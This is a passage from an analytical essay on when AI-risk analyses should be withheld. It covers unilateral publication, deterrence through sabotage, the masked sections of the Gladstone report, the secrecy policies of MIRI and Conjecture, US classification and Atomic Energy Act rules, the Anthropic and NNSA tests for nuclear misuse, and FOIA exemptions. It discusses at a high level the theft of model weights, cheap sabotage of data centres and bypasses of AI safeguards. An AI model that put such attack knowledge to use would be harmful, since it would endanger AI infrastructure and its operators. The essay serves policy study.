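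This can happen even when every group is careful and unbiased. In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, each agent is as likely to overestimate the value of acting as to underestimate it, but the agent with the highest estimate is the one who acts. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. A wrong publication would be less likely if the ten groups' errors were less independent. If they all relied on the same evidence and always reached the same verdict, the chance would go back to 10%.

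When several groups can each publish the same information, it may come out because just one of them underestimates the harm. Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which each group becomes less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel this effect. The most direct way to do this is for the groups to share their evidence and talk, but this is often impractical, and sometimes the sharing is itself hazardous.

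A group that cannot talk to the others can still correct its own estimate. It should estimate the value of publishing on the assumption that it is the most optimistic group and that all the others have decided against it. In one of the paper's examples, where the typical error is 1 unit, each of two agents should act only if its estimate is above 0.54. With four agents, the threshold rises to 1. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledged that few people could do this calculation for a real decision.

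Their last remedy is to defer to others when deciding whether to publish, while keeping one's own opinion. A group could follow existing laws or customs, hold a majority vote, or publish only if it believes such a vote would go in favour. A large group of American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended work on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety rules, which they did at the Asilomar conference the following February. National law is a weaker remedy for AI, because a finding held in several countries will come out in whichever country judges publication most favourably.

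In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues argued that indiscriminate publication by AI laboratories disproportionately helps the least careful developers. Even if 90% of the groups building advanced AI were careful, the other 10% might be the most likely to build and deploy a dangerous system. They also noted that a laboratory can publish withheld work later but cannot undo publication. This is a good reason for caution when the holder is unsure, but a weaker one when the analysis concerns a pending government decision, because the analysis loses most of its value once the decision is made. Wasil and colleagues also accepted that withholding can shut out the safety researchers who would have found flaws in the work.

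The main objection to the principle of conformity is that it would have silenced some people who were right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most of the people with clearance to read them presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had followed an imagined vote among them.

Bostrom and colleagues, who raised the Ellsberg case themselves, replied that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones. They added that the vote might include outsiders, many of whom would have supported Ellsberg. They conceded that more deference could make things worse where other pressures already discourage people from acting alone.

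An official with a restricted AI analysis already has to worry about losing a clearance or a career, and possibly about prosecution, so probably needs no further pressure to stay silent. The argument for deference is much stronger for researchers at competing laboratories and think tanks, because they win attention by publishing first.

Bostrom and colleagues pointed out that the same problem occurs in reverse when any one member of a group can block something worthwhile, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can. If ten offices must each approve the release of a harmless and useful analysis, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the analysis will be withheld 65% of the time. A government that adds reviewers to prevent harmful releases therefore makes it more likely that useful work is withheld.

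### Strategies that need an audience

For some strategies, a rival is the most important reader, although the discussion so far has counted a rival's access to the analysis as a harm. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting the rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. If every government knows this, each has a reason not to seek such dominance.

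A threat of sabotage can deter only those who know about it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore wanted the readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, meaning that each side knows it and knows that the other knows. They also wanted governments to make clear in advance how their responses would escalate. Otherwise, a country whose data centre suddenly failed might mistake a limited warning for the start of a war.

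The espionage and cyberattacks behind the threat have to stay covert, and even the warning can be somewhat vague. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, observed that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without specifying how destructive, and rivals seem unwilling to test the limit. But they rejected "AGI" as a threshold because the term had too little meaning to guide anyone's behaviour. They preferred to use fully autonomous AI research as the trigger, in which AI systems design their successors with very little human involvement.

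Hendrycks and Khoja's essay was a reply to critics, and it shows what open scrutiny can add. David Abecassis had argued that autonomous research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections say the process would take months to years, and that governments could agree on earlier thresholds if that proved too short. Another critic, Jason Ross Arnold, had pointed out that it is hard to see how far a rival's programme has got. They accepted that poor visibility raises the risk of war, but attributed the problem to the race itself, and recommended inspections and other forms of verification.

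A private paper cannot itself threaten a cyberattack, because its authors command no cyber forces. It can persuade governments to adopt a policy of making such threats, and it can let foreign analysts study the reasoning before any government adopts that policy. A proposal for two countries to slow AI development together also depends on foreign readers, because neither country can agree to a proposal its officials cannot read.

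## How do research groups decide what to leave out?

According to Harris and Harris, the White House saw the full text of *America's Superintelligence Project*. Everyone else got a version with masked passages, so the two authors had to decide, passage by passage, what the public could safely read.

Besides visiting data centres, the brothers spoke to dozens of congressional offices, and to constitutional lawyers, energy specialists and current and former staff of AI companies. They wanted to know what a government project to build superintelligence would need to succeed. According to Perrigo, they warned that the weaknesses of existing data centres could cause such a project to fail, but did not argue for or against starting one.

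### What the masks cover

The table shows, for six subjects, what anyone can read and where the masks fall.

| Subject | Readable | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of a data centre | The cost, the length of the outage and the existence of a cheap fix | The component and the technique |
| Chips that monitor and manage servers | What the chips do and who makes most of them | What an attacker could do with one, and some short-term defences |
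| Spying on a computer's electromagnetic signals | The conclusion that some states may be able to steal a model this way | The passage leading up to that conclusion |
| A security flaw at OpenAI | That it could open access to the company's most valuable model | What it allowed users to do |
| AI staff who fail security checks | That the president's executive powers could help | The details that follow |
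| Slowing China's AI programme | The aim, and that powerful national security capabilities would serve it | A long passage on the same subject |

A long masked passage also follows the sentence about OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, so masks also appear outside the chapters on attacks. The brothers sometimes used a label in square brackets, such as "[redacted AI lab]", instead of asterisks. A label keeps the sentence readable but reveals what kind of thing is missing.

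The asterisks reveal very little. The sentence about "denial capabilities" appears twice, with masks of different lengths, so comparing the two doesn't help. Several of the longest blocks repeat the same run of asterisks, which suggests that the brothers padded them. As a side effect, only readers of the full text can tell how much of the report is missing.

Harris and Harris said they masked the attacks because they had "been asked not to share the specific components or techniques", given how serious the weaknesses were and how cheap they were to exploit. They did not say who had asked. They also did not explain why they masked passages on slowing China's programme.

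### How much danger is left in the open

The masks probably protect more against criminal groups than against the Chinese state, the adversary the brothers worry about most. The brothers say that people with experience of state-level operations identify such weaknesses "quickly and casually". Many of the critical components also come from China. For both reasons, a Chinese agency could presumably find the weakness if it wanted to.

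The readable text still creates some risk. An attacker learns that a cheap method exists, that replacement parts can be on back order for years, and that the threat was missing from every well-known security assessment the brothers had seen. The public version also identifies a target by naming the Taiwanese company ASPEED as the maker of 70% of the world's server-management chips, although people in the industry probably already knew its market share.

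Data centre operators can learn from the same sentences that simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive versions of the attack, and that a fix would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. This may be enough to persuade an operator to hire someone to look for the weakness.

The masks do much less to prevent a race. According to the public version, an American project would have to delay China's progress towards superintelligence and run offensive operations from the first day. The brothers add that the United States might find ways to exploit power struggles within the Chinese leadership. A Chinese official could conclude from the visible text alone that advisers to the US government are recommending sabotage, so the masks leave most of the risk that a government will respond by speeding up its own programme.

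Publishing the argument let people disagree with it. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Securing Superintelligence*, a podcast interview with the brothers, the host Nathan Labenz said that some people would read the report as a blueprint for winning the AI race, but that he read it as a warning. He concluded that the United States should avoid such a project and try to rebuild trust with China, because of the number of weaknesses to repair, the harm to American values and the concentration of power. His argument does not depend on the masked passages.

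### What a reader cannot check

The factual claims are much harder to dispute. Without knowing the method or the component, a reader cannot judge whether the $20,000 attack would work. The claim that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI labs relies heavily on anonymous officials and former employees. The brothers support their conclusion about electromagnetic spying with one example they felt able to share. In a live demonstration, an attacker worked out the structure of a small AI model from the power consumption of its hardware. That falls far short of copying a large model, and the redactions hide whatever else the brothers relied on.

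Leaving out details also makes it harder for the accused to respond. A former OpenAI researcher told the brothers about two flaws that together would have let someone reach and copy the company's most valuable model, and said the company had left them unrepaired for months. When Perrigo asked OpenAI about this, a spokesperson replied that it was "not entirely clear what these claims refer to" but that they seemed outdated. That answer may have been honest or just convenient, and TIME could not settle the matter from its copy of the report, which also lacked the details. Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that American AI companies were badly outmatched by Chinese intelligence, which supports the general picture of weak security but none of the specific claims.

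In several places Harris and Harris offer further information or in-person briefings on request, and readers can write to the email address on the title page. They do not say who qualifies, how they would check a request or whether a data centre operator may make one. They also do not mention any review of the draft or name anyone who could overrule their decision to mask something. As far as an outsider can tell, they decided for themselves what to withhold, except for the attack details, which unnamed people had asked them to leave out.

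### Who paid for the report

Neither the 2025 report nor Perrigo names a funder, though Perrigo describes Gladstone as a firm that consults for the US government. Anyone who calls the report government-sponsored may be confusing it with an earlier Gladstone report.

The State Department commissioned that earlier report in November 2022, when Gladstone was a four-person firm founded the year before, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. The report cost $250,000 and drew on more than 200 interviews, according to TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024). Gladstone published it in March 2024 as *Defense in Depth* and warned that unregulated AI could threaten humans with extinction. David Bader, director of the Institute for Data Science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told TheStreet that there was "a lot of hype" but also "a lot of real-world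 threats".

Who paid for the 2025 report could help explain its masked passages. If the government had commissioned the report, it might have been able to classify it. A funder might also have preferred to keep certain passages from the public. There is no evidence that this happened, but readers can't rule it out without knowing who the funder was.

### RAND's open catalogue

RAND, an American research institute, openly published its categories of attack in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so a thief who copies them has the model. RAND also graded defences by the kind of attacker they should stop. According to Harris and Harris's summary, Security Level 3 should stop criminal groups, terrorists and insiders. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state agencies, and Level 5 should stop even those agencies' top-priority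 operations. A Level 5 developer would, among other things, keep the weights on a completely isolated network and routinely inspect every device.

Because this material was public, others could use and criticise it. By 2025, specialists in AI security commonly referred to RAND's levels. One expert told the brothers that the next generation of models might already need Level 4, and that the necessary measures would take at least 18 months to two years. The brothers objected that RAND had covered the theft of weights but not the destruction of data centres or the problems of training one model across several sites. Intelligence officials added that states often train or support criminal groups, so the line between Level 3 and the higher levels is less clear than it looks. Nobody can correct the masked parts of the Gladstone report like this without the full text.

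The comparison is a little unfair to Gladstone. An attacker learns almost nothing new from a broad category such as theft by an insider, whereas the brothers had visited a particular site and put a price on a particular attack. They could not have published that finding in full without helping someone repeat it. They could have described it more generally without masking anything, but then readers wouldn't have known that anything was missing, while asterisks at least show an official which passage to ask about.

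### MIRI's policy of silence by default

Some groups decide to withhold their work before they know what they will find. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Its executive director, Nate Soares, explained the policy in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*.

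Under this policy, a researcher could discuss a new result with colleagues, but it stayed inside the organisation by default. MIRI published a result only after an explicit decision to do so, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. It could also share the result with a narrower audience, such as another closed research group. Soares did not explain who would make the decision or how a researcher could challenge it.

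One of Soares's reasons for delaying publication was the danger of speeding up AI. He compared two kinds of mathematics. Interval arithmetic gives upper and lower bounds for the result of a calculation, which guards against rounding errors but does not make computers faster. If MIRI's discoveries were like that, he thought it should spread them as widely as possible. But probability theory was central to the invention of machine learning, even though an engineer can build an image classifier without thinking much about probability. Soares thought MIRI's work might turn out to be like either one and that it could take years to find out which, so he favoured long delays. He accepted that the danger would be smaller if existing methods were already close to producing very advanced AI, because MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence them.

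He also thought that secrecy helped people think. MIRI's researchers reported that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked. In retreats and rooms where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside, they said they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely. The policy let them have an idea first and worry about publishing it later. This argument would apply even if none of the ideas proved dangerous, but the evidence for it is the researchers' own impressions.

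The remaining reasons had little to do with danger. Soares thought that explaining half-formed ideas took time away from research and did outsiders little good. He compared MIRI's work to Michael Faraday's journals on electricity, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced the subject to a few equations. That is a sensible reason not to write a paper, but it means an outsider who noticed a gap in MIRI's publications could not tell whether the missing work was dangerous, unfinished or not worth writing up.

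MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to recruit researchers, get outside criticism and show donors what they were paying for. Soares also noted that delaying a result gives other people less time to build on it and makes them more likely to waste effort rediscovering it.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the experiment would be useful, if only as evidence of what such a policy does. In its charter, OpenAI had already predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018).

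Little of that evidence reached the public. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, quotes MIRI as saying that its main research initiative had "largely failed" by 2020. This doesn't show that secrecy was to blame, since the research might also have failed if done openly. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called MIRI's secrecy understandable but said that in some areas nobody really knew what it had tried, or why it had worked or not. MIRI could presumably have described some of its failures safely and saved other people from repeating them.

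In a 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it would probably give policy and communications a higher priority than research. A closed-by-default rule suits that work badly, because an organisation cannot change public policy with arguments it keeps to itself. It is unclear whether MIRI ever formally ended its rule. During an online discussion of its 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee wrote that people slightly overestimated how much work it had withheld for fear of speeding up AI. The employee said this fear was the reason for the rule, but not the reason MIRI didn't publish exhaustive lists of its outputs and budget. Once a group is known for secrecy, outsiders may assume that secrecy explains every gap in its record.

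### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture, an AI safety company founded by Connor Leahy, wrote a detailed procedure to address a similar worry. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers only information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, and expressly excludes information that would merely damage the company's reputation. This limit is valuable because it stops managers from using a safety rule to hide an embarrassment.

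The policy gives five examples of hazardous information. Three are obvious: code, techniques and theories that help developers train AI systems faster. The two less obvious examples are the fact that the company uses a published technique for faster training, and the fact that it is even interested in one. Staff should not reveal either, because this would draw attention to the technique.

Conjecture gave each project one of three secrecy levels. Only named individuals were allowed to know about a secret project, a stated group could know about a private one, and anyone could know about a public one. The group for a private project could include people at other organisations. Where possible, Conjecture applied the levels to whole projects instead of single ideas, because people find it easier to keep track of a few large secrets than a hundred small ones.

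When a project begins, its leader meets an "appointed infohazard coordinator", who has access to every secret and private project. They discuss what the project covers, what records already exist, who knows about it and who should know. Anyone can ask for a project to start as secret, and the coordinator needs a good reason to refuse. The team then keeps a written list of who knows the secret and what they may tell others.

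A member who wants to let a new person into a secret project first talks to the project leader, then gives everyone else on the project a chance to object. If anyone objects, the coordinator decides. The coordinator can also veto a newcomer whom everyone else has accepted.

Conjecture justified this caution with the same kind of arithmetic as the leak formula. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, there is only a 21% chance that all of them will.

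Making a project less secret is much harder. Every member and the coordinator must agree before a secret project becomes private. Every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree before a private project becomes public. Conjecture was considering four alignment researchers for this role, including Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but was still waiting for confirmation. A standalone version, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), keeps the requirement but names no outsiders.

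If a release requires everyone's agreement, one mistaken objection can block a harmless one. A company that fears catastrophe may accept that risk, but a think tank that wants to influence a decision next month probably should not.

The outside reviewers are the most promising part of the policy, because they have less to gain from publicity or secrecy than the company does. But all four candidates came from the same small research community, so they might have shared some of the company's blind spots.

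The coordinator's role is the weakest part of Conjecture's policy. The coordinator was Leahy, who was also the chief executive. He could see every secret, veto new readers and decide whether a leak had been deliberate, in which case the leaker would lose their job. If Leahy came under suspicion, the next person in line would judge the case, and the company might bring in outsiders. Staff were also supposed to share secrets by word of mouth where possible, which makes leaks less likely but leaves little for anyone to examine later.

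A group would need to change these rules before using them for a report like Gladstone's. They would not cover an attack on a data centre, because such an attack would slow AI development. They also deal with whole projects, whereas Harris and Harris had to judge individual passages. The policy gives five helpful examples but no general test for whether a new idea belongs with them. A strategy group could still borrow the written list of readers and the outside vote.

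It is unclear whether Conjecture still follows the policy. Leahy ran the company until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the risk of extinction from AI, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*. The version of Conjecture's policy that lists his successors by job title still names him as coordinator. The company asked its staff to sign nondisclosure agreements that repeated the policy, but its leaders could still change the rules.

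## On what legal grounds can a government withhold an analysis?

Gladstone and Conjecture could withhold their own work without citing any law. A US agency can also usually leave an analysis unpublished without giving a reason, but it needs a legal ground to refuse a FOIA request for the document or to punish people for passing it on.

### What officials may classify

Classification is the strongest ground. The Obama administration's Executive Order 13526 still set the rules for it in autumn 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notices* included new guidance on classified material at that time.

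An official with classification authority can classify a document that the government owns, controls or commissioned only if it concerns one of eight listed subjects. The official must also reasonably expect that unauthorised disclosure would damage national security, and be able to identify or describe that damage.

Damage here means harm to the country's defence or foreign relations. Expected damage justifies the Confidential level, serious damage justifies Secret, and exceptionally grave damage justifies Top Secret. The order does not define "serious" or "exceptionally grave", so two careful officials could put the same report at different levels. An official with significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one, and an official with significant doubt about whether to classify a report at all must leave it unclassified. The order gives nobody a right to enforce that last rule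 in court.

The eight subjects are broad:

- military plans, weapons and operations
- information from foreign governments
- intelligence activities and codes
- foreign relations
- scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security
- government programmes that protect nuclear materials
- the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, infrastructure and plans relating to national security
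- weapons of mass destruction

A government study of how to sabotage data centres would qualify as a study of vulnerabilities, and a government forecast of Chinese AI progress would probably qualify as a technological matter. Material that a foreign government supplies in confidence is even easier to classify, because officials may presume that leaking it would do damage. An official would need little justification to classify test results that Britain's AI Security Institute sent to CAISI in confidence.

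The order also prohibits officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that does not need protection. They also may not classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security.

These bans are weaker than they look. An embarrassing fact often damages foreign relations too, so an official can usually find a permitted reason to classify it. Officials who knowingly or negligently break the rules may face discipline, but the order gives outsiders no enforceable right. The bans also apply only to classification. If NIST withheld its report on the 139 bypasses to avoid a political argument, it did not break them, because it could withhold the report without classifying it.

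An agency can classify an unreleased document after someone has requested it under FOIA. It must consider each document separately, and the agency head, deputy head or senior official for classification must take part in the decision or direct it.

Each classified document must carry the classifier's identity, a brief reason and a date or event for declassification. The normal limit is ten years, which an official can extend to 25, with longer protection for human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. AI changes so quickly that a test result about a 2026 model will probably lose most of its sensitivity and most of its value to the public long before ten years have passed.

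People with lawful access to a document can challenge its classification, and the order forbids retaliation against them. Members of the public can ask for a declassification review. If the final appeals panel rules in their favor, its decision binds the whole government unless the president overturns it, according to ISOO.

### Why a private analysis is usually out of reach

Under the ownership rule, an official normally cannot classify a think tank's independent paper, but a contract or prior access to classified information can change this. A contractor or grantee that produces something that seems to require classification must protect the material and send it promptly to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Classified information also remains classified when someone paraphrases it, such as when an analyst repeats a secret briefing in a think-tank paper.

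Private reports that the government receives are a less certain case because the order does not define "control". An official who received the full Gladstone report could presumably limit access to the government's copy, and could classify a memo that combined its findings with intelligence. Neither step would obviously oblige Harris and Harris to withdraw what they had already published.

The order also lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new and damaging. A government analyst's map of the AI industry's weak points could therefore be classified Secret even if it came entirely from public records, although a journalist who used those records to make the same map would be allowed to publish it.

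### Information that is secret from birth

Nuclear weapons are the main exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 creates a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (such as plutonium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Officials can remove data from the category. Executive Order 13526 leaves these rules in place.

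Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists, whoever creates it. No official has to decide to classify it, and the government does not have to own it. They give the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information in 1976. The government classified his work. Anyone who communicates Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe someone will use it to do so, can be fined and imprisoned. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to break the law.

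Patent law can restrict private work too. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office shows defence agencies any application that might affect national security. If an agency concludes that disclosure would be harmful, the patent office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. The order lasts up to a year, and officials can renew it. Inventors who obey the order can claim compensation, but defying it risks two years in prison.

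A secrecy order could cover a new chip or a method of training AI models, but not a strategy paper, because an argument about what governments should do is not an invention. If a company keeps its method as a trade secret and never files a patent application, the patent office has nothing to put under an order.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The best-known test of the nuclear rule came in 1979, when the government asked a federal court to stop *The Progressive*, a left-wing American monthly, from printing "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" by the freelance journalist Howard Morland. Morland had no access to classified documents. He had worked out the principles of the weapon from public material and interviews with scientists and Department of Energy employees.

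American judges are very reluctant to grant a prior restraint, a court order that forbids publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, even though the papers were classified. Classification binds officials and others who have accepted duties of secrecy, but it does not by itself bar a newspaper from publishing a copy it has obtained.

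The government conceded that some of Morland's information was public, but argued that explaining certain concepts together for the first time was dangerous. The physicist Hans Bethe supported the government in a sworn statement that the public literature did not reveal the design concepts in the article. In 1950, the Atomic Energy Commission had persuaded *Scientific American* to burn 3,000 copies of an issue containing one of Bethe's own articles.

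In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin blocked publication of an article about the hydrogen bomb, first with a temporary order on 9 March and then with a preliminary injunction on 28 March. He accepted that nobody could use the article to build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid failed approaches and build one sooner. He reasoned that a mistaken ban could be corrected later, while mistakenly allowing publication might lead to nuclear war.

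Warren also distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers case, which concerned a history of events at least three years old. In that earlier case, the government gave no convincing reason why publication would do more than embarrass the country, and it had no specific statute to rely on, whereas in Warren's case it had the Atomic Energy Act.

He saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. This is the strongest part of his reasoning, and it resembles the case for masking the method of an attack on a data centre. But it did not fully answer Morland and his editor, Erwin Knoll, who were using the technical details as evidence that official secrecy gave a false sense of security.

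The defendants in the case refused security clearances, which would have restricted what they could write, so they could not attend the closed hearing. Their lawyers accepted clearances but could not tell their clients what they heard. An investigator for the American Civil Liberties Union found technical reports on hydrogen bombs in a public library at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the government responded by reclassifying the reports and closing the library. When the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, he answered in a classified opinion that the defendants never saw.

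In September another newspaper, the *Press Connection* in Madison, published a letter containing much of the same information. The government then dropped its case, because an injunction against one magazine could no longer keep the information secret. On 1 October the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit issued a one-word dismissal of the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), and *The Progressive* printed the article soon afterwards.

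No higher court decided whether Warren was right, so his ruling does not bind other judges. It still shows that a court may treat a synthesis of open sources as dangerous even when most of the parts are public. A government that wanted to suppress a private AI analysis could use that argument, but AI has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act. The government would also need strong evidence of direct and immediate harm. It might have such evidence for a working method of disabling a data centre, but would struggle to produce it for a forecast that a rival will soon gain a decisive advantage.

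The Federation of American Scientists, which filed a brief in the case, urged the two sides to settle outside court. It expected similar conflicts over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA.

### Nuclear tests of AI models

The nuclear rule can apply to AI companies when they test whether their models could help someone build a nuclear bomb. A good test requires expert questions and correct answers, and some of the answers may be Restricted Data. If the model answers correctly, the transcript might be Restricted Data as well.

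Anthropic handled this by bringing in the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that, from April 2024, NNSA experts tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of Anthropic's Claude models in a top secret environment. The company said it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and others so they could run their own tests.

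The public has learned much less. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it said that it did not publish the results of these evaluations and that the NNSA gave it only high-level metrics and guidance, so even the developer doesn't see everything the government knows about its model. Restricted Data is an obvious reason for withholding the material, although Anthropic has not said how much of it falls into that category and how much is classified in the ordinary way.

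Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) could say more about the classifier they built together to sort dangerous nuclear conversations from harmless ones. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* gives its accuracy as 96% in preliminary testing. Testing it required realistic examples, but the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, they generated hundreds of artificial test cases from the agency's example prompts.

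This seems a sensible compromise, and other developers could copy the method. But outsiders still have to trust the NNSA's judgement of which questions are dangerous. They also can't infer from a filter's accuracy how much an unfiltered model knows.

The Biden administration wanted to make such testing routine. Its *Memorandum on Advancing the United States* (2024) called for facilities that could run classified and unclassified tests of AI models, including tests that use Restricted Data.

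Zhang and Henderson think the Atomic Energy Act could also apply to AI models themselves. If a chatbot explained how to build a nuclear weapon, its developer might be communicating Restricted Data, even if the model had assembled the explanation from public sources. For a model that stays on the company's servers, filters might limit the problem to particular outputs. For a model that anyone can download, the weights themselves might be "born secret", because filters are difficult to enforce. No court has ruled on this.

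Zhang and Henderson also point out that a company's own warnings could count against it. If a developer has written publicly that its models may soon pose nuclear risks, prosecutors could argue that it had reason to believe the outputs would injure the United States. A cautious company lawyer therefore has a reason to cut frank passages from a safety report, even those that contain no nuclear secrets. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and a procedure open to every developer, since informal conversations with officials may work for a few large laboratories but not for smaller ones.

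### Controlled but unclassified

Most government writing about AI contains nothing as dangerous as a bomb design, but an agency can sometimes limit who sees it by labeling it controlled unclassified information (CUI). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), the label needs a specific legal or policy basis, and an agency cannot use its general discretion or its own assessment of the risk as that basis.

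An official list of approved categories includes weaknesses in information systems, which would cover many AI security assessments. A broad argument about whether the United States should race China would be much harder to fit into any of the listed categories.

The regulation expressly excludes information that a private organisation keeps in its own systems and neither received from the government nor created for it. A think tank's independent paper is therefore outside this system too.

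Agencies must decide whether to release a record under FOIA based on its content and the statutory exemptions, not its CUI label, as the National Archives' *What's the distinction between CUI and FOIA* explains. The Code of Federal Regulations' *CUI Program Management* also forbids agencies to cite FOIA as their authority for applying the label. Without that ban, an agency could label a document because it expected to withhold it, then use the label as the reason for withholding it.

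The same rules preserve whistleblower protections and let authorised holders challenge a label anonymously. The holder must keep protecting the document while the challenge is pending, so an agency can restrict it temporarily even if the label is wrong.

### The FOIA exemptions

FOIA has nine exemptions, and four matter most for AI analyses. To withhold a record under an exemption, an agency must usually also reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. The Protect Democracy Project relied on this rule in its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), which requested the White House's AI review framework.

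**Exemption 1** protects national security information. The agency must show that an executive order allows secrecy and that officials have properly classified the record under that order. A judge can read the record in private and decide independently, but judges usually give substantial weight to a plausible and detailed explanation from the agency. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities, which is an obvious candidate for this exemption.

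**Exemption 3** applies when another statute forbids disclosure. That statute must leave the agency no discretion, set particular criteria for withholding, or refer to particular types of material. If Congress passed it after October 2009, it must also cite the exemption. The Atomic Energy Act qualifies, so an agency can use it to withhold nuclear results from an AI test. The agency doesn't have to show foreseeable harm, because Congress has already prohibited disclosure.

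**Exemption 4** protects trade secrets, as well as confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from an outside source. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Court did not decide whether the promise is required. Companies no longer have to prove that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm, but a federal appeals court in New York held in 2022 that the agency must still foresee some harm to the commercial interests of whoever supplied the information.

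An AI company's unreleased evaluation scores could easily meet this test. A CAISI analysis of a model anyone can download would be a poor fit, because CAISI wrote the analysis and no company supplied the model in confidence.

**Exemption 5** protects internal government documents that an opponent in a lawsuit could not normally obtain. For policy papers, the agency usually relies on the deliberative process privilege. It must show that the document came before a decision and was part of the discussion that led to it. The privilege is meant to let officials give frank advice, and Bostrom raised the same concern about the Federal Reserve's transcripts. It expires after 25 years.

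A draft recommending that the government restrict a certain model would probably qualify for the exemption. The rule officials finally adopted would not, nor would most of the purely factual material they could separate from the advice. Courts have often extended the exemption to papers by outside consultants an agency has hired. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to extend it to outsiders pursuing their own interests, so an AI company that lobbied an agency about its own regulation would have difficulty claiming it.

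### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, a public body can withhold information under section 24 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000 if it needs to do so to safeguard national security. Even then, it must release the information unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. A minister can certify that the exemption is necessary, and the certificate is hard to overturn, but the body must still weigh the public interest.

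This test would apply to many documents of the AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department. But section 23 protects information that comes from or relates to the intelligence and security agencies, with no public-interest test. Those agencies include GCHQ and its National Cyber Security Centre, so if the Centre's staff contributed to an assessment of an AI model, their contribution could stay secret however useful it would be to the public.

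Regulation 1049/2001 governs access to documents that European Union institutions write or receive, including those of the AI Office, a part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Under Article 4(1)(a), an institution must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security, defence or international relations. It must explain how disclosure could cause specific harm, and the risk must be reasonably foreseeable, not just hypothetical. If it shows this, it does not weigh the harm against the public's interest in seeing the document. EU judges give institutions wide discretion in assessing such risks, but an institution must still release any part of the document that the exception does not cover.

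The difference would matter for a report showing that officials had ignored a dangerous flaw in a widely used AI model. A British department would have to count exposing that failure as a reason to publish, but the European Commission would not if the public-security exception applied. American law is closer to the European rule because Exemption 1 has no public-interest test. However, Executive Order 13526 allows agency heads to release classified information in exceptional cases when the public interest outweighs the need for secrecy.

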